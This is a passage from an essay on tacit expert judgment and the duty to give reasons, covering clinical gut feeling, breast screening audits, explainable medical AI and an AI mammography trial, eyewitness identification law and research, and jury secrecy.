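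The examination suggested nothing serious in 3,369 of the children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of those six, and with 44 children who did not have a serious infection. About one in 23 of the children who had worried the doctor was seriously ill, compared with about one in 830 of the rest. A gut feeling was 25.5 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

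Van den Bruel and colleagues looked for what had set off the feeling. The strongest everyday trigger was a parent saying this illness was different from anything the child had had before. Drowsiness, unusual breathing and not laughing also contributed. But all the recorded features together accounted for only about a third of the variation in the doctors' gut feelings.

A larger English study was less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children with coughs and chest or throat infections. Clinicians who had a gut feeling that something was wrong were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers accounted for other factors, including the child's symptoms, the feeling did not predict whether the child would get worse or be admitted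 within 30 days.

Differences between the two studies may explain their conflicting results. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling about 20% of the children, and the Belgian doctors about 3%. In England the feeling was closely associated with crackling sounds in the chest, which the clinician had already written down, so it added little to the notes. Some children may also have avoided hospital because a worried clinician treated them. The Belgian figure, though impressive, depends on two children. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a later study of feverish children, also found gut feeling of limited use for predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from junior doctors. It makes sense for a doctor with an unexplained worry to examine the child again or ask a colleague, which does little harm if the worry is groundless, but the evidence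 does not support treating the feeling as a diagnosis.

### Estimating the risk of a lung clot

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the lungs. It can kill quickly, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. Doctors can estimate the risk themselves or use a scoring rule such as the Wells score, which adds up points for things like a fast pulse, recent surgery or a previous clot.

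NEJM Clinician summarises a comparison of doctors' unaided judgment with the Wells and revised Geneva scores in 1,038 French and Belgian emergency patients, 31% of whom had a clot. The doctors classed each patient's risk as low, moderate or high before knowing the outcome. Their judgment had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. Of the patients the doctors classed as low risk, 7.6% had a clot, compared with about 13% of those each score classed as low risk.

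This is a better result for the doctors than most comparisons in Meehl's tradition, but the comparison was uneven because the doctors had seen the patients, while the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from recorded data. The doctors included trainees, and *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a 2024 review, notes that accuracy tends to rise with experience, so a hospital with mostly junior staff might do better with the score.

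Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, reached the opposite conclusion from the records of 1,566 patients who had a lung scan at a Swedish hospital. Scans that doctors ordered on a hunch found a clot 15% of the time. Following one of four scoring rules would have raised this to between 18% and 26%, depending on the rule. But the researchers counted a scan as ordered on a hunch whenever the notes mentioned no scoring rule and the patient had not had a particular blood test. Doctors may have had other reasons for ordering these scans. For example, the researchers mention that adding a suspected clot to the request got a patient scanned within one hour instead of three. The figures are better evidence that doctors order too many scans than that they are bad at estimating risk.

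Scoring rules and doctors' judgment are not entirely separate. The Wells score gives three points, the most it gives for any item, if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, so applying the rule requires the kind of judgment it is supposed to replace.

### How breast screening checks its readers

Screening programmes regulate radiologists' training and practice and track their results, but none requires radiologists to explain how they recognise a tumour. In the United States, federal rules require new readers to interpret 240 breast examinations under supervision, and then at least 960 every two years. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) expects its readers to interpret at least 5,000 a year, about ten times the US minimum rate.

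Some evidence supports these minimums. Raat and colleagues cite a study in which readers with 2,000 to 4,999 cases a year detected cancers better than those with 1,000 or fewer, but readers with more than 5,000 did no better than the middle group. On that evidence, the American minimum looks too low and the British one higher than it needs to be. But good readers may attract more work, so the higher volume may not be what makes them better. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features*, a 2024 paper on the images that trainees find hardest, states that none of the current criteria for certifying readers strongly predicts how well they perform.

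Most European programmes, including the NHS, also use double reading. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. American radiologists usually read alone. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review published in January 2026, describes a 41-year-old woman whose mammogram showed a slight distortion in only one of the two standard views. One reader did not report it, but the other recommended further tests, and a biopsy found cancer. Cases like this are not rare. Gandomkar and colleagues took all 40 of their cancer images from cases that one of two Australian radiologists had missed. However, two readers with the same training may well overlook the same cancers.

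An audit compares radiologists' decisions with what happened to the women whose mammograms they read. American clinics must follow up every positive mammogram, compare it with the biopsy result and review each radiologist's figures at least once a year. Audits are a good way to count false alarms, which are common. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 10% of women screened in North America are recalled and about 0.3% have cancer. Of 1,000 women screened, about 100 would be recalled, and at most about three of those would have cancer.

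Missed cancers are harder to count, because a woman with a clear result may later receive her diagnosis somewhere else. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear mammogram and before the next one. The NHS finds these by matching its screening records with cancer registrations, and reviewers then re-examine the earlier mammogram. Since the reviewers know that cancer followed, they may see signs that few readers would have acted on at the time, much as the FBI's examiners saw details in the Madrid print once they believed it was Mayfield's.

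Even a perfect audit would provide little information about how many cancers an individual American radiologist misses. A radiologist who read the legal minimum of 480 examinations a year would see only one or two cancers, so measuring the share they catch would take decades. The NHS gets round this with a twice-yearly test called PERFORMS, in which its readers judge a set of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and see how they compare with their colleagues. The readers know they are being tested, as in forensic laboratories' proficiency tests, and they see far more cancers than in a normal week's work.

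### What the law asks of doctors

When a patient sues over a mistake, English courts judge the doctor largely by what other doctors would have done. The rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice accepted by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", and the jury found for the hospital.

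This standard has the same weakness as the *Frye* test for expert evidence, since a whole profession may share a bad habit. The House of Lords addressed this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing problems had suffered brain damage in hospital after a doctor failed to come when nurses called. She said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion in a doctor's favour if it has no logical basis, though they expected this to happen rarely. They accepted the opinion supporting this doctor, and the family lost.

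*Bolitho* requires a justification, not a process explanation. The reasons can come from experts who had no part in the decision, so a doctor who acted on a hunch can win if other competent doctors can give good reasons for doing the same.

The courts have also applied these rules to errors of the trained eye. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women developed cervical cancer after laboratory staff had reported their smear tests as negative. Experts for the two sides disagreed about what the slides showed. The trial judge resolved that disagreement himself, then asked whether a reasonably competent screener could have passed the slides as normal. He found that none could, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Nobody needed to know what the original screeners had been thinking, because other people could still examine the slides.

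Patients have a separate right to information. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was unusually small, faced a risk of 9 to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because serious harm to the baby was much less likely and the obstetrician thought most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew. The shoulders got stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

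*Montgomery* gives patients a right to know what may happen to them, but not how the doctor reached a conclusion. A woman deciding whether to be screened should hear that mammograms miss some cancers and cause many false alarms. She has no right to an account of how a radiologist tells a tumour from a harmless shadow, and no radiologist could fully give one.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

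Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they have good theories of materials and loads. Medicine often lacks such good theories, so London thought doctors should rely more on careful tests of whether something works.

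Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London added that doctors' own decisions often rely on associations they cannot spell out, and that people can invent a rationale for almost any decision afterwards. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis. Unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for this, London argued, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". London still wanted developers to test each system against normal care, however accurate it seems, and hospitals to use it only for the tasks on which it has passed.

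*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that the comparison with drugs is misguided, because medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, while anyone may take an aspirin. This example shows that some tools need trained users, but not that those users must understand every step between input and output.

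A more serious difficulty is that an accurate system may not make patients healthier. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that a diagnosis helps only if a doctor interprets it properly and acts on it. People are more inclined to reject a computer's advice when they cannot see how it works, even if it has a good record. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good. That is a sensible reason to measure patients' health as well as the system's accuracy, as London also recommended, but it does not show that the system doctors understand will lead to better health.

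Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match opaque ones, particularly on tables of meaningful data such as medical records. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) reports that interpretable models can perform as well as the best opaque ones and reveal hidden flaws in them. Where an interpretable model performs as well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

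One such flaw appeared in a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home might have killed some patients with asthma. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was simple enough to read, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same thing. London replied that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. Both points are right. A trial in that role would probably have exposed the danger, but reading the model exposed it before any patient was at risk.

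Other critics hold that patients are owed more than good results. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs for health outcomes, but adds that medicine also involves relations between people, and that some medical decisions, such as who receives scarce treatment, are questions of justice. Someone refused a transplant may reasonably want reasons they can evaluate, which a good average result does not supply. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque systems make it harder for doctor and patient to reach a decision together. This matters most when the right choice depends on what the patient values, and less in reading a mammogram, where everyone involved wants to find a dangerous cancer if there is one.

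### An opaque system in a Swedish screening trial

A large trial in breast screening has since tested London's approach. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images. In both groups, radiologists had the final say on whom to call back.

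Gommers and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

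Radiologists working with the AI therefore caught a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that their reading workload fell by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, and some might never have caused symptoms.

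For this reason the researchers had made interval cancers their main measure. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in the rate, which they narrowly did. The trial did not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, and it was not designed to measure deaths.

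None of these conclusions depends on knowing how the system arrived at a score. The trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support, so the two groups were alike in other respects, and a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from how the mammograms were read. Doctors can use the same method to learn that lithium works. The trial also partly addresses the concern raised by Hatherley and colleagues, since it measured what happened when radiologists used the AI in their normal work, with whatever tendency they had to ignore its advice or defer to it.

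The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the radiologists and the rule for deciding when a second one was needed. It did not show that the AI could read mammograms alone, or that the results would be the same with other software or in a country where women are screened at different ages or on different machines. A lithium tablet contains the same substance wherever a patient takes it, but a developer can change an AI system with an update. Without an explanation of how the old version worked, a hospital can't use the trial to predict how well the new one will perform, and would have to test it again or watch its results closely.

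## Why do courts accept an eyewitness who can only say "that is him"?

A hospital can check a radiologist's record, but a witness who picks a robber out of a line-up has probably never done so before. She is not an expert, so Rule 702 does not apply to her. But recognising a face is a tacit skill, one of Polanyi's examples, and courts let a witness use it without explaining how it works, even though a jury may convict someone largely because she identified him.

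People recognise their friends easily but are much worse with unfamiliar faces, and most eyewitnesses saw a stranger once, often briefly. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), DNA tests have cleared more than 375 convicted people in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses helped to convict about 70% of them. These cases don't show how often witnesses are wrong, because nobody knows how many identifications the police collect.

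### What the courts ask instead

*Neil v. Biggers*, a 1972 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a Tennessee woman who had been raped by a young man with a butcher's knife. Over the next seven months the police showed her several suspects and 30 to 40 photographs, and she identified nobody. Then two detectives walked Biggers past her on his own and, at her request, had him say "shut up or I'll kill you". She had no doubt that he was the man, and when a lawyer later questioned her, she said there was "just something" about his face "that I don't think I could ever forget".

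Showing a witness a single suspect is called a showup, and it is suggestive because she can guess whom the police have in mind. The justices accepted this, but held that the jury could hear the identification because it was reliable all the same. They listed five factors for judges to consider:

- how good a view the witness had of the criminal;
- how much attention she paid;
- how accurate her earlier description was;
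- how certain she was when she identified the suspect;
- how much time had passed since the crime.

A witness can satisfy all five without saying how she recognised the face. The justices also gave the woman credit for rejecting every earlier suspect. An eyewitness rarely has a better track record than that, but the rejections show only that she was willing to say no.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977) confirmed this approach. An undercover officer, Jimmy Glover, had bought heroin through a partly open door and described the seller to a colleague. The colleague thought he knew who it was and left one photograph in Glover's office. Two days later Glover identified the man in it as the seller. The Court rejected an appeals court's rule that would have excluded any identification obtained by needlessly suggestive means, partly to deter police from using them. It told judges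 to weigh the five factors against the "corrupting effect" of the suggestion, and to leave all but the most doubtful identifications to "the good sense and judgment of American juries". Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the defendant might well be innocent.

Under *R v Turnbull*, which the Bar Human Rights Committee (2012) describes as still the leading case, English judges must warn jurors when a prosecution depends substantially on a disputed identification. The judge must tell them to take special care and explain why, including that "a mistaken witness can be a convincing one" and that several witnesses can all be mistaken. If the identification is poor and nothing else supports it, the judge must stop the case. The warning cautions jurors against assuming that a sincere witness is accurate, but it doesn't help them identify which sincere witnesses are wrong.

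### How suggestion improves the score

Three of the *Biggers* factors, the witness's view, attention and certainty, depend largely on her own account. In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed that a single remark can change such accounts. People watched a security video of a gunman and then picked someone from a set of photographs that did not include him, so all of them were wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect". They later said they had been more certain and had seen the gunman better than witnesses who were told nothing. The remark had just as strong an effect on people who denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly denied that position had mattered.

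The American test has a serious flaw because a judge is supposed to weigh signs of reliability against any suggestion by the police, but that suggestion may have produced some of those signs. For example, when an officer congratulates a witness on her choice, her identification looks more reliable even though it is no more accurate.

A witness's description of a face is also a weak guide to whether the identification is right. The National Academies report that when people see a stranger in poor conditions, those who describe the face well are not much better at recognising it. Paying attention helps only if the witness was looking at the face, and many victims look at the weapon.

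The case of Uriah Courtney shows several of these problems together. A man attacked a 16-year-old girl in California, and she and a passing driver described him as white, with brown hair and a goatee. The police showed them Courtney's photograph with those of five fillers, people known to be innocent. Only two of the fillers had any facial hair, and the officer in charge knew which photograph was the suspect's. The girl said Courtney's was "most similar", but she was not sure and put her confidence at 60%. At the trial she said she would never forget what he looked like. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA from her clothing excluded him and matched a man who lived near the scene.

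### Do a witness's reasons help?

Under the committee note to Rule 702, experts should explain how their experience led to their conclusion. If judges asked the same of eyewitnesses, some of the fullest explanations might come from the least accurate witnesses. In 1994 David Dunning and Lisa Beth Stern showed people a film of a staged theft, asked them to pick out the thief, and then asked how they had decided. Accurate witnesses were more likely to say that the face had "popped out" at them, or that they had just recognised it and could not explain why. Inaccurate witnesses were more likely to describe comparing the photographs and eliminating the others, a method that always leaves somebody, even if the thief is not there.

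*Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation* (Ayala, Smith and Wells, 2025) reports a similar result from a far larger experiment, with more than 6,000 participants. The researchers trained software to distinguish the explanations of accurate and inaccurate witnesses. Accurate witnesses tended to use absolute language, describing how well one face matched their memory, while inaccurate witnesses tended to use relative language, comparing the faces with each other. Wording, confidence and speed each helped to predict accuracy, and the three together predicted it best.

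In the choice blindness experiments, people worded true and false explanations almost identically. An eyewitness's wording is more informative, mainly because it reflects how strong the memory is. "I just knew him" would be a poor justification from an expert, but it is modest evidence that an eyewitness is right. It would stop being evidence if lawyers or police officers taught witnesses to say it.

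Asking witnesses for a fuller account can even make their identifications less accurate. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who spent five minutes describing the face of a bank robber they had seen on video were then worse at picking him out. They called this effect verbal overshadowing. It resembles Polanyi's claim that attending to the parts of a skilled act can disrupt the whole. In 2014 more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment. Describing the robber just before the line-up lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, but describing him straight after the video, with a delay before the line-up, lowered them by only about four.

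The robber was in every line-up, so the experiment could not show whether describing him had damaged people's memories or made them more reluctant to choose. Either way, police should take descriptions early, and they can hardly search for a suspect without one. A code of practice quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R v Preddie* requires English police to record a witness's first description.

Jurors may also misread the reasons they hear. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* summarises research in which people were less inclined to believe a highly confident witness who mentioned a particular facial feature. Findings differ on how well people can judge identifications. *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025) found that evaluators failed to use valid signs of accuracy available to them. *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*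 (2024) found that people had some ability to distinguish correct identifications from incorrect ones, and that AI assistance improved it for some kinds of explanation.

### Confidence at the first test

For years psychologists told courts that a witness's confidence meant very little, and in 2005 Georgia's highest court told judges to stop inviting jurors to consider it. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), Wixted and Wells argued that this advice went too far. They agreed that confidence at trial is nearly worthless, but held that it is a good guide to accuracy when police test a witness's memory for the first time under proper conditions and immediately write down how sure she is.

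Their best-known example is Jennifer Thompson, who told a jury in 1985 that she was sure Ronald Cotton had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA cleared him. When Thompson first saw his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew. Her initial uncertainty was the clearest warning in the case, and a court that ignored confidence altogether would have missed it.

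Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, tested the argument on data from the experiment by Ayala and colleagues. Participants had seen a mock culprit at a simulated distance of between 10 and 210 feet. The measure was the share of identified suspects who were guilty:

accuracy = guilty suspects chosen / (guilty suspects chosen + innocent suspects chosen)

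These are the results for line-ups that showed all six faces together, about half of which included the culprit.

| Confidence | Guilty suspect chosen | Innocent suspect chosen (estimated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 262 | 65 | 80% |
| Medium | 219 | 20 | 92% |
| High | 414 | 9 | 98% |

The 98% depends on the design of the line-up as well as on memory, because it leaves out witnesses who chose a filler. When the culprit was absent, 52 people confidently chose somebody. The researchers counted a sixth of them, about nine, as having chosen the suspect, since a mistaken witness is equally likely to choose any of the six people in a fair line-up. If we include fillers, 414 of the 483 highly confident choices were right, or 86%. Leaving fillers out raises the figure to 98% because most mistaken witnesses choose people whom the police know to be innocent. If all 52 had chosen an innocent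 suspect instead, perhaps because he was the only one with a goatee, accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 89%.

The reliability of an identification also depends on how often the police suspect the right person. Wixted and colleagues had earlier studied 348 real witnesses in Houston. Nobody could be sure who was guilty, so they used a statistical model to estimate that only 35% of the line-ups contained the culprit. At that rate, about 96% of the high-confidence choices in the table would still be right, but only 68% of the low-confidence ones.

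The model estimated that high-confidence identifications in Houston were about 97% accurate, assuming that half the suspects were guilty. Critics replied that the line-ups might have been biased against innocent suspects, for example if a witness had already seen the suspect's picture on social media. Wixted and Mickes refitted the model to allow for this bias and found no sign of it. They also showed that the model could recover the true share of guilty suspects from the laboratory data. These results make the Houston estimate more credible but do not confirm it.

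The more important dispute is about witnesses who barely saw the culprit. In an experiment by Ayala and colleagues, confident identifications were still 89% accurate at 210 feet. In another, by Lockamyeir and colleagues, they were only 63% accurate at 20 metres, though just 19 people had confidently chosen a suspect at that distance. Wixted and Mickes point out that witnesses seem to know when their view was bad. A third of participants confidently identified a suspect at 10 feet, and fewer than 3% did so at 210 feet. This is reassuring about witnesses in general, but less so for a defendant identified by one of the few who were confident, because prosecutors are more likely to take a confident witness to trial.

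*Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes later findings on adults as mixed. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* notes that highly confident witnesses have generally been less accurate when they were shown only one person instead of a proper line-up. The National Academies cite a study in which confident witnesses who scored badly on a test of face recognition were much more likely to be wrong, so testing a witness could help a court judge how reliable the identification is.

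Past wrongful convictions offer some support for Wixted's view. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes his 2025 analysis of more than 900 exonerations. His team found records of the first identification in 208 of them. The witness had confidently chosen the innocent suspect in only 18 of these cases. In the rest, the witness had hesitated, chosen a filler or said that the culprit was not there, which was an early warning. The cases without records may differ, and a sample made up only of wrongful convictions can't show how often confident witnesses are right. Expert opinion has moved in the same direction as Wixted's. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, a 2024 survey, found that specialists now accept that a witness's confidence at the first identification may be informative if the line-up is conducted properly.

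### Changing the line-up

Reformers have concentrated on how the police obtain an identification. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't reveal it by a glance or a change of tone. Fillers who fit the witness's description keep the suspect from standing out. Telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent makes it easier for them to choose nobody. Asking them right away how confident they are puts their doubts on record before anyone can remove them. A National Research Council panel recommended most of these measures in 2014, along with video recording, and the US Justice Department issued similar guidelines in 2017.

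Psychologists have also urged police to have some evidence against a person before putting him in a line-up. In one survey, a significant share of American police agencies thought they needed little more than a hunch, or nothing at all. If the Houston estimate is right, about two-thirds of the suspects in line-ups there were innocent, and a witness could have picked any of them by mistake.

The popular reform of showing witnesses the faces in a lineup one at a time may have been a mistake. Researchers recommended it from the 1980s because it seemed to produce a better ratio of correct to mistaken identifications. But that ratio can improve simply because witnesses become more cautious. In studies that separate skill from caution, witnesses do slightly better when they see all the faces together. In the data from Ayala and colleagues, d′, a measure of that skill, was 1.96 for faces shown together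 and 1.69 for faces shown one at a time.

Some state courts have gone beyond *Manson*. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's supreme court told judges to consider many more factors drawn from research, and ordered new jury instructions. These explain how stress, distance, police feedback and other factors affect identifications. They also state that "eyewitness confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells criticise this statement because it doesn't distinguish identifications that police obtained under proper conditions from those they didn't. When Athan Papailiou and colleagues tested the instructions on mock jurors in 2015, the jurors convicted less often, but they became about as sceptical of good identifications as of bad ones. Massachusetts has instead restricted identifications made in court, where a witness can tell who the defendant is by who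 sits beside the defence lawyer.

These reforms control the conditions in which the witness makes her judgment, rather than requiring better reasons from her. A court can check those conditions afterwards. A judge can find out whether the officer knew who the suspect was, but not what made a face look familiar. Under an experimental method, the witness would judge only how similar each face is to her memory, and a statistical procedure would determine whether that amounts to a match. The National Academies report that this method is highly accurate in the laboratory, but want trials in real cases before police adopt it.

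### People and machines that compare faces

Forensic face examiners compare two photographs, such as a security camera image and a passport picture, usually feature by feature, so they don't rely on memory. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, and some police forces employ them. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested both groups and several others on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The median AUC was 0.93 for examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. Scores varied widely within each group.

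The researchers also tested four algorithms. The oldest, from 2015, did no better than the students, but the best, from 2017, had an AUC of 0.96. Combining its rating with one examiner's gave better results than combining the ratings of two examiners, apparently because the person and the machine made different mistakes.

In 2023 Alice Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers were about as accurate overall as examiners, but faster and more likely to declare a wrong match very confidently. The examiners' explicit method may therefore restrain their confidence more than it helps them see a match.

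The 2017 algorithm is long out of date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still tests new ones, and the best make far fewer errors on good photographs. Police use such systems to search millions of pictures. If the culprit is not in the database, the computer may return an innocent person who looks very like him, the same danger as in the Madrid fingerprint search. A line-up is then a poor check, because the suspect will look more like the culprit than fillers chosen from a description do.

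This happened to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. A face search had produced his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video then picked him from a photo line-up. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

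## Who may decide without giving reasons?

A jury that convicts someone on an eyewitness's word does not have to say why it believed her, though a judge trying the same case alone usually would. Some academic panels and drug-sniffing dogs do not have to give reasons either, but courts require them from judges, government agencies and police officers. The stakes cannot explain the difference, because juries decide many of the most serious criminal cases.

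### Juries

In a British or American criminal trial, jurors normally return a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty". They discuss the evidence in private, and nobody else learns which witnesses they believed or how they judged a weak point in the case.

American courts mostly refuse to hear evidence of how jurors reached a verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pena-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) traces this refusal to an English case of 1785, in which Lord Mansfield would not hear jurors' evidence that they had decided by a game of chance. Today, when someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars jurors from testifying about what anyone said during deliberations or about any juror's mental processes. The rule lets them testify only that outside information or influence reached the jury, or that the verdict form contains a mistake. In *Tanner v. United States*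 (1987), the justices applied the rule even to evidence that some jurors had been under the influence of drugs and alcohol during the trial. They feared that losing parties would pester jurors, that jurors would stop speaking frankly, and that verdicts would never be final.

Nine American jurisdictions follow a looser version, known as the Iowa rule. Jurors there cannot testify about their own thoughts or motives, but they can describe events that other jurors could confirm. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that this distinction is sensible, since a juror can probably report what someone said more reliably than what changed her own mind. Congress rejected the Iowa rule when it adopted Rule 606(b) in 1975, to protect the finality of verdicts.

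*Pena-Rodriguez* created an exception to the rule that generally bars courts from using jurors' testimony about their deliberations to overturn a verdict. A Colorado jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassment and unlawful sexual contact after two teenage sisters identified him. Two jurors then told his lawyer that a third, a former law enforcement officer, had said he thought the defendant "did it because he's Mexican". The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the trial judge must be free to consider the jurors' account. The exception covers only clear statements suggesting that racial bias was a significant motive for a vote to convict, so it does not reach bias that a juror never voices.

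For everything else, courts rely on checks that come before the verdict. Lawyers question prospective jurors about bias, the judge can watch the jurors during the trial, and jurors can report one another. These checks test whether jurors are fit to decide, not the reasoning behind their decision.

### What a convicted person must be able to understand

A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a politician and attempting to murder the man's partner, after a trial of Taxquet and seven others that lasted more than two months. Only four of the judge's 32 questions to the jury concerned Taxquet. These covered little more than whether he was guilty, and the jury answered "yes" to each. Taxquet argued that it was illogical to expect less reasoning from the courts that impose the heaviest penalties.

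In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Clear directions from the judge and precise questions to the jury can help, and the court also considers whether the defendant can appeal. It found Taxquet's trial unfair because he could not tell which evidence had counted against him or how the jury saw his part in the crime compared with his co-defendants'. The court contrasted his trial with the French trial of Maurice Papon, an official involved in the wartime deportation of Jews, in which the jury answered 768 questions.

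Such safeguards let a defendant work out how jurors could reasonably have reached their verdict, but they do not show that the jurors reached it that way. Under reforms in Belgium and Norway, judges who had not joined the jury's deliberations helped to write its reasons or wrote them alone. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the outcome of the case, questioned whether such reasons would reflect what the jurors thought. They may be a good justification for the verdict, but they are very weak evidence of how the jurors reached it.

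According to the Law Gazette, traditional juries existed at the time in only 10 of the 47 countries that had signed the human rights convention. In October 2026 the British government dropped a plan for judges to try some criminal cases alone. The plan covered cases with a likely sentence of under three years, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). But the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) still proposes trial by judge alone for long and technical fraud cases. Judges who sit alone give reasons, so some people convicted of fraud may learn more about why they were convicted than people convicted of murder by a jury.

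### English judges and public bodies

In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), a couple had bought a flat that a valuer reported to be free of obvious problems with subsidence. When they tried to sell it, another surveyor from the same firm found structural movement, and they sued. Each side called experts, and the trial judge preferred the firm's. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* notes that he wrote 29 pages without adequately explaining why. He mentioned how the experts had reacted to questioning, but the trade magazine *Building* reports that this left the Court of Appeal "none the wiser". The appeal court ordered a new trial.

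According to O'Hanlon (1999) in *Friday Law Report*, Lord Justice Henry gave two main grounds for requiring judges to give reasons. The losing side needs them to see whether it can appeal, and having to write them concentrates the judge's mind. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found partial support for the second ground in a 1999 review of experiments. People thought more carefully if they knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose views they did not know. If they learned this only after deciding, they mostly looked for arguments to defend their decision.

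Henry also left room for tacit judgment. When a case depends on which witness is telling the truth, the judge may need to say only whom he believed, because "there might be nothing else to say". When experts disagree and have offered analysis, the judge must respond with analysis. The duty to give reasons therefore depends on whether there are reasons to give. This is a sensible limit, although judging honesty by demeanour is a skill on which judges rarely get feedback.

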